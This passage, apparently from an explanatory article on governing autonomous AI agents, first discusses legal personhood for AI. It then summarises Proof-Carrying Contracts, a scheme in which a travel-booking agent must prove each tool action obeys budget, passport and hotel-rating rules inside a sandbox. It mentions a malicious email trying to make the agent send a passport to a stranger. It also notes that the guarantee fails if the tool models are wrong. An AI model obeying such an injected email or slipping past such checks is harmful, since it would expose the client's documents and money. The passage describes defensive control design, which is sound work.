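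*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) defends limited legal agency for AI as a practical way to assign liability, pool assets and make long-term contracts. It points out that corporations have legal agency without consciousness, which answers the objection that an AI has no mind. The objection that an AI has no money remains. For commercial agents like the bakery's, holding the deployer liable is simpler. The case for personhood is better where, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes, an AI has no identifiable human sponsor, but such an AI would still need assets before anyone should rely on its promises.

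### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (PC2) avoids the need to punish an agent by stopping a forbidden action before it happens. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Their contract has three rules that must hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
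- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. The agent can reach the outside world only through approved tools, and each request to use one must come with a mathematical proof. In simplified form, the agent must prove this:

**For every situation that fits what the agent can see, every result the action could have must obey the contract.**

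The Airlock also requires a model of what each tool can do, so that it doesn't allow actions with unknown effects. Circumstances can change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof must allow for a stated amount of change. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may be hard.

Suppose the agent has booked one night for €900. It can prove that a second booking of up to €1,100 is allowed, but not one of €1,101. No valid proof exists for booking a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5. If the agent tries to send the passport to a stranger because of a malicious email, the Airlock rejects that too. The agency gets its €300 once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

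The paper proves that the rules hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock work and the models describe the tools correctly. If the model leaves out a €100 fee that a hotel adds at check-in, a valid proof will not protect the budget. The code for a version of the construction in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, is public. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, so it does not show how often a real agent would succeed.

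PC2 can enforce only what the parties can state precisely. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties must agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict as the truth. The bakery would have the same difficulty with email, because someone would have to define which messages count as accepting an order. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract, not chains like the flour order.

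Within these limits, PC2 restricts the agent in a way that benefits both sides. The family can rely on the agent without trusting it, and the agency knows that the family can't withhold the fee once the work is done. The €2,000 limit also counts bookings as soon as the agent makes them, before any money moves, so it addresses commitments more directly than an ordinary payment cap. But any booking within the limit can still leave the family with a bill, even if the agent followed all three rules and the family dislikes the hotel.
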